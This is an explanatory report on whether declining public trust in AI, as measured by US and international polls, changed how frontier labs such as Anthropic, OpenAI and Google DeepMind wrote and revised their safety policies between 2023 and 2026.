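# Has Declining Public Trust in AI Changed How AI Labs Practise Safety?

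## What would count as public distrust changing safety practice

Public trust in AI is people's willingness to rely on AI systems, or on the companies that make them, to act competently and responsibly. The most relevant companies here are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. To keep their models from causing harm, these labs test them for dangerous abilities, add safeguards, protect them from theft and occasionally withhold one from release. Laws require some of this work. Much of the rest is done under voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law enforces and that a lab can rewrite when it likes.

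It is hard to establish whether public distrust of AI and the companies behind it has made the labs more careful. Public worry grew in the same years that the labs were writing safety policies and hiring safety staff, but this does not show that one caused the other. Labs also talk about safety constantly, regardless of poll results, so their talk is weak evidence that distrust has changed their practice.

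### Trust, concern and salience

The standard definition of trust in organisational research comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whom one cannot fully monitor or control. The paper traces this willingness to that party's ability, benevolence and integrity. With AI, people can easily judge these qualities differently, for example by thinking a chatbot very able and its maker dishonest. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), which reviews how researchers measure AI trust, cites interviews about AI health apps in which confidence in the apps' outputs was separate from trust in the companies. Intending to rely on a system is different from both, so heavy use of a product does not show that people trust the firm selling it.

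Concern is worry about AI's effects, and it can rise while trust in a given company stays the same. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, and so whether it affects their votes or purchases.

American pollsters ask about all three. To measure trust, Bentley University and Gallup ask, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" To measure concern, Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. To measure salience, Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words.

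Concern, trust and the priority people give AI have not moved together. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows concern rising from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and then barely changing. Trust rose slightly between 2023 and 2025, while concern held steady, and then fell from 31% to 27% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The category closest to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, "Advancement of computers/technology", drew 1% or less through September 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll in which a quarter of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it among their top two issues.

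Salience is the hardest of the three to measure. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, pointed out that the "most important problem" question mixes two quantities. These are importance (*I*), the weight a person gives an issue when judging politicians, and problem status (*P*), the distance between what the person wants and what the person is getting. Each person names the issue with the largest product, *I × P*. Suppose a voter gives AI a weight of 0.2 and a problem score of 5, for a product of 1.0, and gives inflation a weight of 0.3 and a score of 4, for a product of 1.2. The voter answers "inflation", and the survey doesn't record that AI was a close second. If inflation then eases, the voter may answer "AI" without caring about it any more than before.

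Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" makes little difference. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found that answers to the two questions were very similar, and that both mostly tracked how much of a problem something was. A figure near zero therefore shows that almost everyone is more worried about something other than AI, but it doesn't show that AI affects no votes. An issue with low average salience can still have what Good Authority (2024), a political science site, calls an "issue public", a group of people who care intensely about one topic and are more likely than others to vote on it, protest or write to officials.

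Whom people distrust also matters. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to measure trust in government, AI companies and AI technology separately. People who trusted government more were more likely to favour regulating AI, while those who trusted the companies or the technology more were less inclined to support restrictions. Distrust of AI companies therefore goes with more support for regulation and distrust of government with less, so a general collapse of trust in institutions might put less pressure on labs than a loss of trust in labs alone.

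### Safety practice and the scale of response

Safety practice is what a lab does to prevent harm: testing, safeguards, staffing, security, outside review, and delaying or withholding models. Some researchers use a narrower definition. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked only at technical research meant to make large-scale misuse or accidents unlikely, and counted 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. That count misses decisions that produce no paper, such as hiring security staff or holding a release for another month of tests. The focus on large-scale harm also excludes cases where a chatbot harms one user at a time, which is the sort of harm that ends up in court.

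A lab that wants to answer public distrust can do so in ways that differ enormously in seriousness:

1. A statement. An executive gives a speech, or the company publishes a post saying that it takes the problem seriously.
2. A changed policy text. The lab rewrites its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.
3. A changed product. Users meet something different, such as an age check or a refusal where the model used to comply.
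4. A changed internal process. Somebody new can block a release, or a test that used to be optional becomes a condition of launch.
5. A delayed or withheld model. The lab gives up revenue, or a lead over rivals, for the sake of safety.

The steps are in rough order of cost and difficulty of reversal, not of how much harm they prevent. A good product filter may prevent more harm than a month's delay. A lab also doesn't have to take the steps in order. Many organisations change their written policies without changing their daily work, which sociologists call decoupling.

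Even the top step does not establish a lab's motive. In spring 2026 Anthropic said it would limit access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, because a wider release might put it in criminals' hands. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing", Fast Company Middle East reported. If Altman was right, withholding a model can also be reputational management, meaning action to improve how a company is seen whether or not it changes the risk. A lab could have both motives, which is partly why it is hard to tell what drove the decision.

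Distrust can also affect safety practice by keeping a lab from weakening it. A lab under no pressure might drop a test or shorten a review. If distrust prevents this, it has a real effect on safety but produces no new policy or delayed launch. Evidence of this kind of influence will always be thin, so a search for visible changes probably underestimates the effect of distrust.

### Four explanations for one sequence

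Suppose trust in a lab falls and the lab then adopts a safety measure. At least four stories fit.

Public opinion may have led the lab to change its safety practice for commercial reasons. Delaney and colleagues argue that a company with a better reputation for safety will probably find it easier to attract talented staff and customers, and that it has more to lose from a public disaster. If distrust threatens a lab's reputation, hiring or sales, tightening safety is one way to protect them.

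An accident may have caused both the distrust and the change in safety practice. If a model does something terrible, people are appalled and engineers fix the fault, but the engineers might have fixed it just as fast without any press coverage. This pattern is likely to be common because events shift public attention. Covid-19 became voters' top worry once the virus was spreading, and Good Authority uses it to show how events can override political messaging. Discussing the poll that Jain reported, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that "a crisis" will be what finally makes AI salient. If so, public pressure will peak when labs also have the most technical reasons to change course, and it will then be hardest to tell which of the two caused a change.

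The labs' own warnings also alarm the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) attributed part of the backlash to such rhetoric and quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, saying that some of the talk was "not necessarily responsible". In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a public asked to absorb disruption for a future that the industry's own builders call "miraculous or apocalyptic". In this case, a lab issues warnings and adopts safety measures because it believes the technology is dangerous, so the public distrust that follows the warnings is not the cause of the measures.

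There is some direct evidence that warnings can have this effect, at least on concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. The respondents had chosen to attend and were already worried, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about the wider public. The survey also measured concern rather than trust, and a company that warns people candidly might gain their trust even as it frightens them.

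Finally, a lab may have changed its practice because of a rival or a regulator, with public opinion playing no part. It might copy a competitor's safeguard that corporate buyers like, or comply with a new law. But legislators sometimes act because voters are angry, so it also matters why the law passed. If it passed because of public distrust, then distrust did change the lab's practice, through the legislature.

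### Six tests

None of the following tests is decisive alone. Together they can make one of the four explanations much likelier than the others.

The first requirement is that public trust fell before the safety practice changed. Polls date shifts in opinion only roughly. Pew asked Americans its concern question in August 2024, June 2025 and June 2026, so a policy change in March 2026 falls between two polls a year apart, and they can't show whether opinion shifted before or after it. The relevant date is also when the lab made the decision, which may be months before the announcement.

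A company's stated reason for changing its safety practice is better evidence if it was given at the time than if it was given once the outcome was known. It is still weak evidence, since few companies will write that they added a safeguard because people dislike them when they can cite safety instead. A reason that embarrasses the company, or that it gives to investors or under oath, deserves more weight than one given in a blog post.

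The most useful test is whether a safety practice costs the company something. This test comes from signalling theory, the study of how actions reveal intentions that words cannot. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) states that an action is informative only if it would carry "real net costs when faked", meaning costs that remain after subtracting any benefits to the company. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer a model's training, began as a safety technique, but Delaney and colleagues note that it also makes models more helpful to users. A lab would therefore want it even if nobody cared about safety.

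CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals by when the lab incurs the cost. With tied hands, a lab makes a public commitment and incurs a cost only if it breaks it. Sunk costs fall at the start, as with building a testing facility. Installment costs recur, as with continuing outside verification. Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the lab can earn them back, for instance by investing in models that are easier to interpret and may sell better as a result. Most voluntary commitments are tied hands, and the penalty for breaking one may be small. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses governments that want to reassure rivals over AI, warns that public disapproval is probably too small a penalty to make a promise credible when the gains from breaking it look enormous. It adds that a reputation for restraint makes such promises more believable.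 If that also holds for companies, the labs that most need a credible promise because the public distrusts them will find it hardest to make one at low cost.

Outsiders must also be able to verify the change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on 30 indicators using only what the companies had made public, so a company could keep a promise and still score badly because it had published no proof. Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as not teaching attackers how their defences work. A change that nobody outside can check is therefore unproven, though it may still have happened. Better evidence comes from embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with close to an employee's access to a lab's staff, systems or records.

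A change in safety practice is a new practice rather than a gesture if it lasts. The natural time to check is the lab's next major release, when press coverage has died down and a competitor is about to launch.

The last test is whether labs under less public pressure made the same change. If every lab adopts a measure around the same time, including labs that faced little public anger, a new law or technical finding is a better explanation than distrust. This comparison is limited because most survey questions are about "AI" or "businesses", and distrust that general affects every lab. The test works best when the pressure has a single target, as in a scandal or boycott. Even then, a competitor under less pressure may copy the targeted lab, which would make a real effect of public opinion look like an industry trend.

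### An invented example

Everything in this example is made up. In January, newspapers report that a chatbot made by a lab called Quillfen told several people to stop taking their heart medicine. Between January and April, the share of people who trust Quillfen falls from 40% to 28%. In May, Quillfen announces that it will delay its next model by eight weeks so that outside doctors can test it.

A contract shows that Quillfen hired the doctors in early February, before any poll had registered the fall in trust, which favours the accident as the trigger. Quillfen mentioned only patient safety in its public announcement, but it told investors in a letter the same week that hospitals were cancelling subscriptions because they no longer trusted the company, and that it had extended testing from four weeks to eight to win them back. The delay cost Quillfen five weeks of sales, less than it had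 claimed, because the model was not finished until the third week. Outsiders can verify the testing because the doctors published their own report. The change did not carry over to the next model, which Quillfen released after nine days of checks by its own staff. Two rivals that had no scandal brought in no outside doctors, which makes a regulator or an industry trend an unlikely cause.

The most reasonable interpretation is that the accident led to the testing, and that public distrust, through its effect on the hospitals, doubled the length of the testing. Quillfen reached the top step of the scale once, but its ordinary practice did not change.

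### Routes from opinion to practice

Public opinion affects a lab only through people who act on it. Customers can leave, and investors can demand a higher return or stay away. Employees can object or resign, and job candidates can turn the lab down. Injured users can sue, which brings the lab's conduct before a judge or jury and makes its internal documents public. Voters can elect legislators who write safety rules. The last group is the lab's own public relations staff, who read the polls and respond with advertising, lobbying or promises. Distrust can then affect the company without reaching the people who test its models.

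## What polls show about trust in AI and in AI companies

Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly began falling only a year ago, and it has fallen most sharply among young adults. In most other countries with comparable data, trust is still rising.

### A one-year decline in trust

The clearest evidence of a decline comes from the annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup. The survey covered 5,458 adults in May 2023 and 5,835 the following spring (Gallup, 2024). The table gives the results through May 2026. "Trust" means trusting businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

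| Year | AI does more harm than good, all adults | Same, ages 18–29 | Trust businesses, all adults | Same, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40% | 30% | below 23% | – |
| 2024 | 31% | 27% | 23% | – |
| 2025 | 31% | 36% | 31% | 30% |
| 2026 | 39% | 47% | 27% | 20% |

Americans were about as pessimistic about AI's effects in 2026 as in 2023, but they still trusted businesses somewhat more than they had in 2023. Gallup describes the latest drop in trust as not large.

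Trust among adults under 30 fell by ten points in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. No other age group is as distrustful, according to Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026). Young adults also turned against AI first. In 2025, the share of them who thought it did more harm than good rose nine points, while the national figure didn't change.

Gallup's yearly polls can't show when in those twelve months trust changed direction. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses daily polls by Morning Consult, which ask people whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing". A brand's net score is the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it. The average for ten leading AI brands rose from 6.2 in early 2025 to 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the downturn coincided with bad headlines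 about layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbots' effects on mental health and privacy. The polls can't show which of these issues, if any, contributed to it.

Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust scores fell by 5.5 points for xAI, 5 for Meta AI and 2.2 for OpenAI, but rose by 1.4 for Anthropic and 6 for Google's Gemini. If distrust makes labs more careful, xAI and Meta had more reason than Google to change their safety practices that year.

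One measure shows no decline. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Two surveys that far apart would miss a rise followed by a fall, so Pew's result is compatible with the other two series, but it suggests that the net change since 2024 is small.

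On the available evidence, trust was low but rising in 2023 and 2024, so a safety policy that a lab wrote in those years is unlikely to have been a response to falling trust. The lab could have been responding to the low level of trust or to the public's growing concern about AI. Trust may also have fallen before 2023, when the Bentley-Gallup series on AI begins.

### Concern rose earlier

Most of the rise in Pew Research Center's measure of concern about AI came soon after ChatGPT's release, when it went from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The share of adults who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

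The national figure for concern has been flat since 2023 because different age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

On a different question, Quinnipiac University (2026) did find a recent increase. The share saying AI would do more harm than good in people's "day-to-day life" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share saying it would do more good than harm fell by only four points, from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell by seven. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion, though separate samples can't show how individuals changed their answers.

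The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good had stopped rising by September. It was 53% in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, although the labs' own leaders had just been warning the public about their technology. Any fear those warnings caused did not show up in the answers to this question.

### What the wording does

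*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys, all with random samples. More people were negative than positive in every survey, but the gap depended heavily on whether the pollster offered a middle answer. In Pew's June survey, 37% chose the middle answer, 52% were negative and 9% were positive. In Quinnipiac's March poll, which had no middle answer, 55% were negative and 34% were positive.

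Gallup and Quinnipiac ask nearly the same question, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how people who think AI does equal amounts of harm and good would answer if they had to choose. Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults online in May 2026 and offered "equal amounts" as an answer, which 52% chose. Two months earlier, Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone without offering that answer, and 11% gave no opinion. The share answering "more good" was 25 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll than in Gallup's, and the share answering "more harm" was 16 points higher.

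The two polls also differ in that Quinnipiac asks about people's own daily lives and Gallup about society. Still, the comparison suggests that many people in the middle lean towards AI when pushed, and that the 9% figure understates how many see some good in it. Strong feelings are more often negative. Roser cites an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults from October 2026 in which 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

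Opinion about the speed of AI development seems to depend much less on which answers a poll offers. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Gottfried and colleagues asked a similar question in February and let people say that they were not sure, which 16% did. Only 19% chose "about right" and 2% "too slowly", but 63% still chose "too quickly". Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes a poll in which six in ten registered voters also thought AI was developing too fast.

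Changes in wording can also affect a trend. Roser notes that Pew's 2021 question began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew now asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)" but treats the results as one series. The 2021 and 2022 figures are almost identical, so the change of wording probably explains little of the later jump.

### Distrust of the technology and distrust of its makers

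Trust in AI's answers barely changed while views of its effects got worse. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of adults who thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time was 22% in April 2025 and 21% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who said that the people and organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. By September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

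People rate named AI companies more favourably than the industry as a whole. In a survey of 1,048 adults in May 2026, Laughlin found that "AI companies" had a net score of −14 for using AI responsibly, whereas the average net trust in individual AI brands was well above zero. The questions differ, but familiarity probably explains part of the gap. On average, 58% of Americans had no opinion of a given AI brand, and for Anthropic the figure was 73%. Many people who distrust AI companies evidently have no view of Anthropic, even though the trade press covers its safety policies heavily, so their distrust gives it little reason to behave better than its competitors.

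Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over and found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%. YouGov ran the survey online in November and December 2025 using a panel of volunteers, a method Roser excluded because it can badly bias results, and a large sample doesn't fix that problem. But Anthropic had no obvious interest in making AI companies look less trusted than the federal government, so the result is more credible than a flattering one would have been.

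In Laughlin's survey, the federal government scored −28, well below AI companies. This conflicts less with Anthropic's results than it seems to, because Laughlin asked who can be trusted to *use* AI responsibly, while Anthropic asked who should *make decisions* about it. People may think AI companies are more competent with the technology than the government is and still not want them to set the rules. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, even though few trusted it.

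Few people give the labs credit for their safety work. Only 13% of the adults in Laughlin's survey agreed that AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products could do, and the same share agreed that the companies respond quickly when harm occurs. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies in their top three, 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth, and 27% chose slowing development for safety's sake. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if development slowed as a result. People are evidently more willing to support a safety rule that slows development than a slowdown as a policy of its own.

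### The parties changed places

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The parties were level in 2025. Roser reports that by June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned.

The same reversal explains why Pew's overall figure for confidence in companies did not change. Between 2024 and 2026, the share lacking confidence rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Views of the government shifted more. The share who doubted its ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

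Other pollsters have found a similar partisan split over AI companies. Laughlin reports that Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. The Washington Times (2026) described an Axios Harris poll in which the parties' views of AI companies were roughly the same in 2024 and far apart two years later. Gallup also finds that Republicans are still the group most likely to trust businesses with AI, but in its polling their trust fell the most, from 41% to 35%.

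The presidency changed hands between Pew's two surveys, and the new administration embraced the AI industry. Some of the Democrats' distrust is therefore probably directed at the companies' political allies. A lab could not reduce that distrust by testing its models more thoroughly.

### Use rose while attitudes soured

Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Pew changed the question between the two surveys, but others found the same trend. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Quinnipiac University's March poll, reported in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the share using AI to research topics they were curious about had risen from 37% to 51% in under a year. Over the same period, the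 share who answered that AI does "more harm than good" rose by eleven points.

Using AI doesn't seem to make people distrust it. The heaviest users in Anthropic's survey, who used AI every day both at work and at home, trusted every institution on the list, including AI companies, more than the general public did. Among people who used AI daily at work, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. This doesn't show that use creates trust, because enthusiasts probably adopt a new technology first. As AI spreads to people who are less keen on it, or whose employers expect them to use it, the number of users can grow while the average opinion gets worse.

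Young adults tend to be more sceptical of AI than older people, despite being more familiar with it. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of those under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Laughlin measured net trust in AI brands at 4.1 among Generation Z and 17.7 among millennials, the next generation up. He notes that Generation Z gives low scores to brands of all kinds, but that the gap is unusually wide for AI.

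How trust varies with age also depends on whether the question is about brands or about AI. In Laughlin's May survey, 48% of people aged 65 and over did not trust AI at all, about twice the share among millennials.

### Other countries

The decline in trust is mostly limited to a few countries. Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, and Laughlin gives year-on-year changes for 15 of them. Among those 15, net trust fell between April 2025 and April 2026 only in the United States (by 1.4 points), Canada (3.1) and Australia (6.5). It rose by 11 points in Indonesia, 9.9 in India and 4.6 in the United Kingdom. Levels of net trust vary even more, from 80.4 in Nigeria to 18.0 in the United States and 3.0 in Canada.

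Countries rank similarly in surveys about AI in general. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. Concern can coexist with trust, however, as Brazil is also one of the countries where trust in ChatGPT is highest.

Hope and anxiety about AI can also rise together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. The share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% in a year, while the share who said such products made them nervous rose by two points to 52%. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points, and trust in ChatGPT there increased over the following year.

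The United States stands out most for distrust of its own government. Only 31% of Americans trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the AI Index comparison. The average was 54%, and Singapore reached 81%. Americans who want the labs restrained therefore have less faith than people elsewhere in their government to do it.

### What people worry about, and how much it matters to them

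Most of these polls measure how people feel about AI when a pollster brings it up. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents did not have to choose between those goals and lower prices. The best evidence that AI ranks low among voters' concerns is still that very few people name it when Gallup asks an open question about the country's most important problem.

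Job loss is the top worry about AI in many surveys. It was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey, at 64%, ahead of people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. People's lower concern about their own jobs may help explain why such a widespread worry has so little salience.

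The share of people who fear an AI catastrophe varies widely with the question asked. In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. When Laughlin gave people a list of 16 criticisms of AI companies, 20% agreed that there was a real risk of the companies' products ending human civilisation. Being "somewhat concerned" about a possibility takes much less conviction than agreeing that the risk is real. Quinnipiac also found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

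Data centres were an issue in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. Quinnipiac's March poll found 65% against building one in their community and 24% in favour, with electricity costs the most common reason for opposing it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll with much more favourable results, with 37% supporting a data centre in their area and 28% opposing it. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to monthly energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. Higher electricity costs were the biggest concern for 29% of respondents, and job loss for 21%.

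A lab's safety team can do little to calm these fears, because testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't lower electricity bills or save jobs. But a lab can better protect children and private data by changing its product. Those were the only two areas in which a majority of respondents to Anthropic's survey wanted the government to play more than a minimal role, with 56% choosing privacy and 52% child safety.

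## How lab safety policies and spending changed from 2023 to mid-2026

Frontier labs made most of their strictest safety promises in 2023 and 2024, then loosened several of the most important ones in 2025 and 2026. This timing fits poorly with the idea that public distrust drove the changes. Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly was flat or rising while the labs tightened their policies, and it fell in the year Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause.

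### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights from theft and reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The other four commitments were grouped under public trust and included watermarking AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what models can do.

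The stated purpose of the promises was "to promote the safe, secure, and transparent development and use of generative AI". They were a stricter step but a narrow one, since the July version covered only models more powerful than any then available. Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies complied. Half of the promises aimed to earn public trust, which links them more closely to public opinion than any later step. But the White House organised the promises, so they are better evidence of political pressure than of labs responding to polls.

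Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a set level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The sets of safeguards were numbered by AI Safety Level (ASL), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Its central pledge, as worded in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

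Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had wanted its own staff to "treat important safeguards as requirements for launching (and training) new models". It had also hoped for a "race to the top" in which rivals copied the policy. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three frameworks made safety policy stricter, since none of the labs had had one before. Anthropic credits its own example for the other two labs' frameworks. It has an interest in saying so, but imitation of a rival explains the timing at least as well as public distrust does.

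Also in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, with the stated aim of safe and trustworthy AI. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks below limits they had set. This was stricter too, because it extended safety frameworks to companies that had none. But two signatories, Z.ai and Mistral, had not published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

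It is unclear whether two later revisions of Anthropic's safety policy made the company more cautious overall. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter schedule had made teams test frequently rather than thoroughly. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research and began requiring staff to make a positive case that a model was far from dangerous. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it.

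### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

In the most disputed line of *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

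OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring for misuse after release. An outside researcher told them this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test in advance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular use. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad it had updated the framework at all.

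OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but it would now release a model with "high" capability if the safeguards were good enough. This change was smaller than it sounded, because the old rating already measured the risk that remained after safeguards.

The revision also made some rules stricter. OpenAI began writing reports on whether its safeguards worked, and it required safeguards during development, before any release, for models that reached the most dangerous level. On balance, the revision still loosened the policy, mainly because rules give less protection if they can be relaxed when a rival misbehaves.

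OpenAI explained the revision by saying that as models improve, "safety will increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place". It credited its own testing and outside experts, and didn't mention public opinion. Dropping persuasion would have been an odd response to public opinion, since about half of the Americans in Anthropic's survey later that year said they feared AI-driven misinformation. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added manipulation to its framework.

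### Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that stop users from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. In the same month, it loosened the ASL-3 security standard, dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.

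Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause on February 24, 2026, the largest reversal in the record. Its policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until the model's risks are contained or its lead is gone. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is probably the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other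 cases, but doesn't promise to.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models arrived before the results. Second, "the policy environment has shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth," the company wrote, and safety had made little progress in Washington. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

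Competition is a recurring theme in these changes. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" and that it had implemented ASL-3 alone at reasonable cost. It was therefore loosening its policy to avoid a sacrifice that no rival had yet forced it to make.

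The political reason is the most relevant to the effect of public distrust. Most Americans had distrusted businesses with AI for years, and Anthropic was pointing out that this had not produced federal rules. It hopes that publishing the gaps between its own safeguards and its industry-wide recommendations will raise "public awareness" and so lead to better policy. Anthropic thus treats public opinion as something that could lead to laws that bind everyone, and doesn't present it as a reason to hold itself to a higher standard than its rivals.

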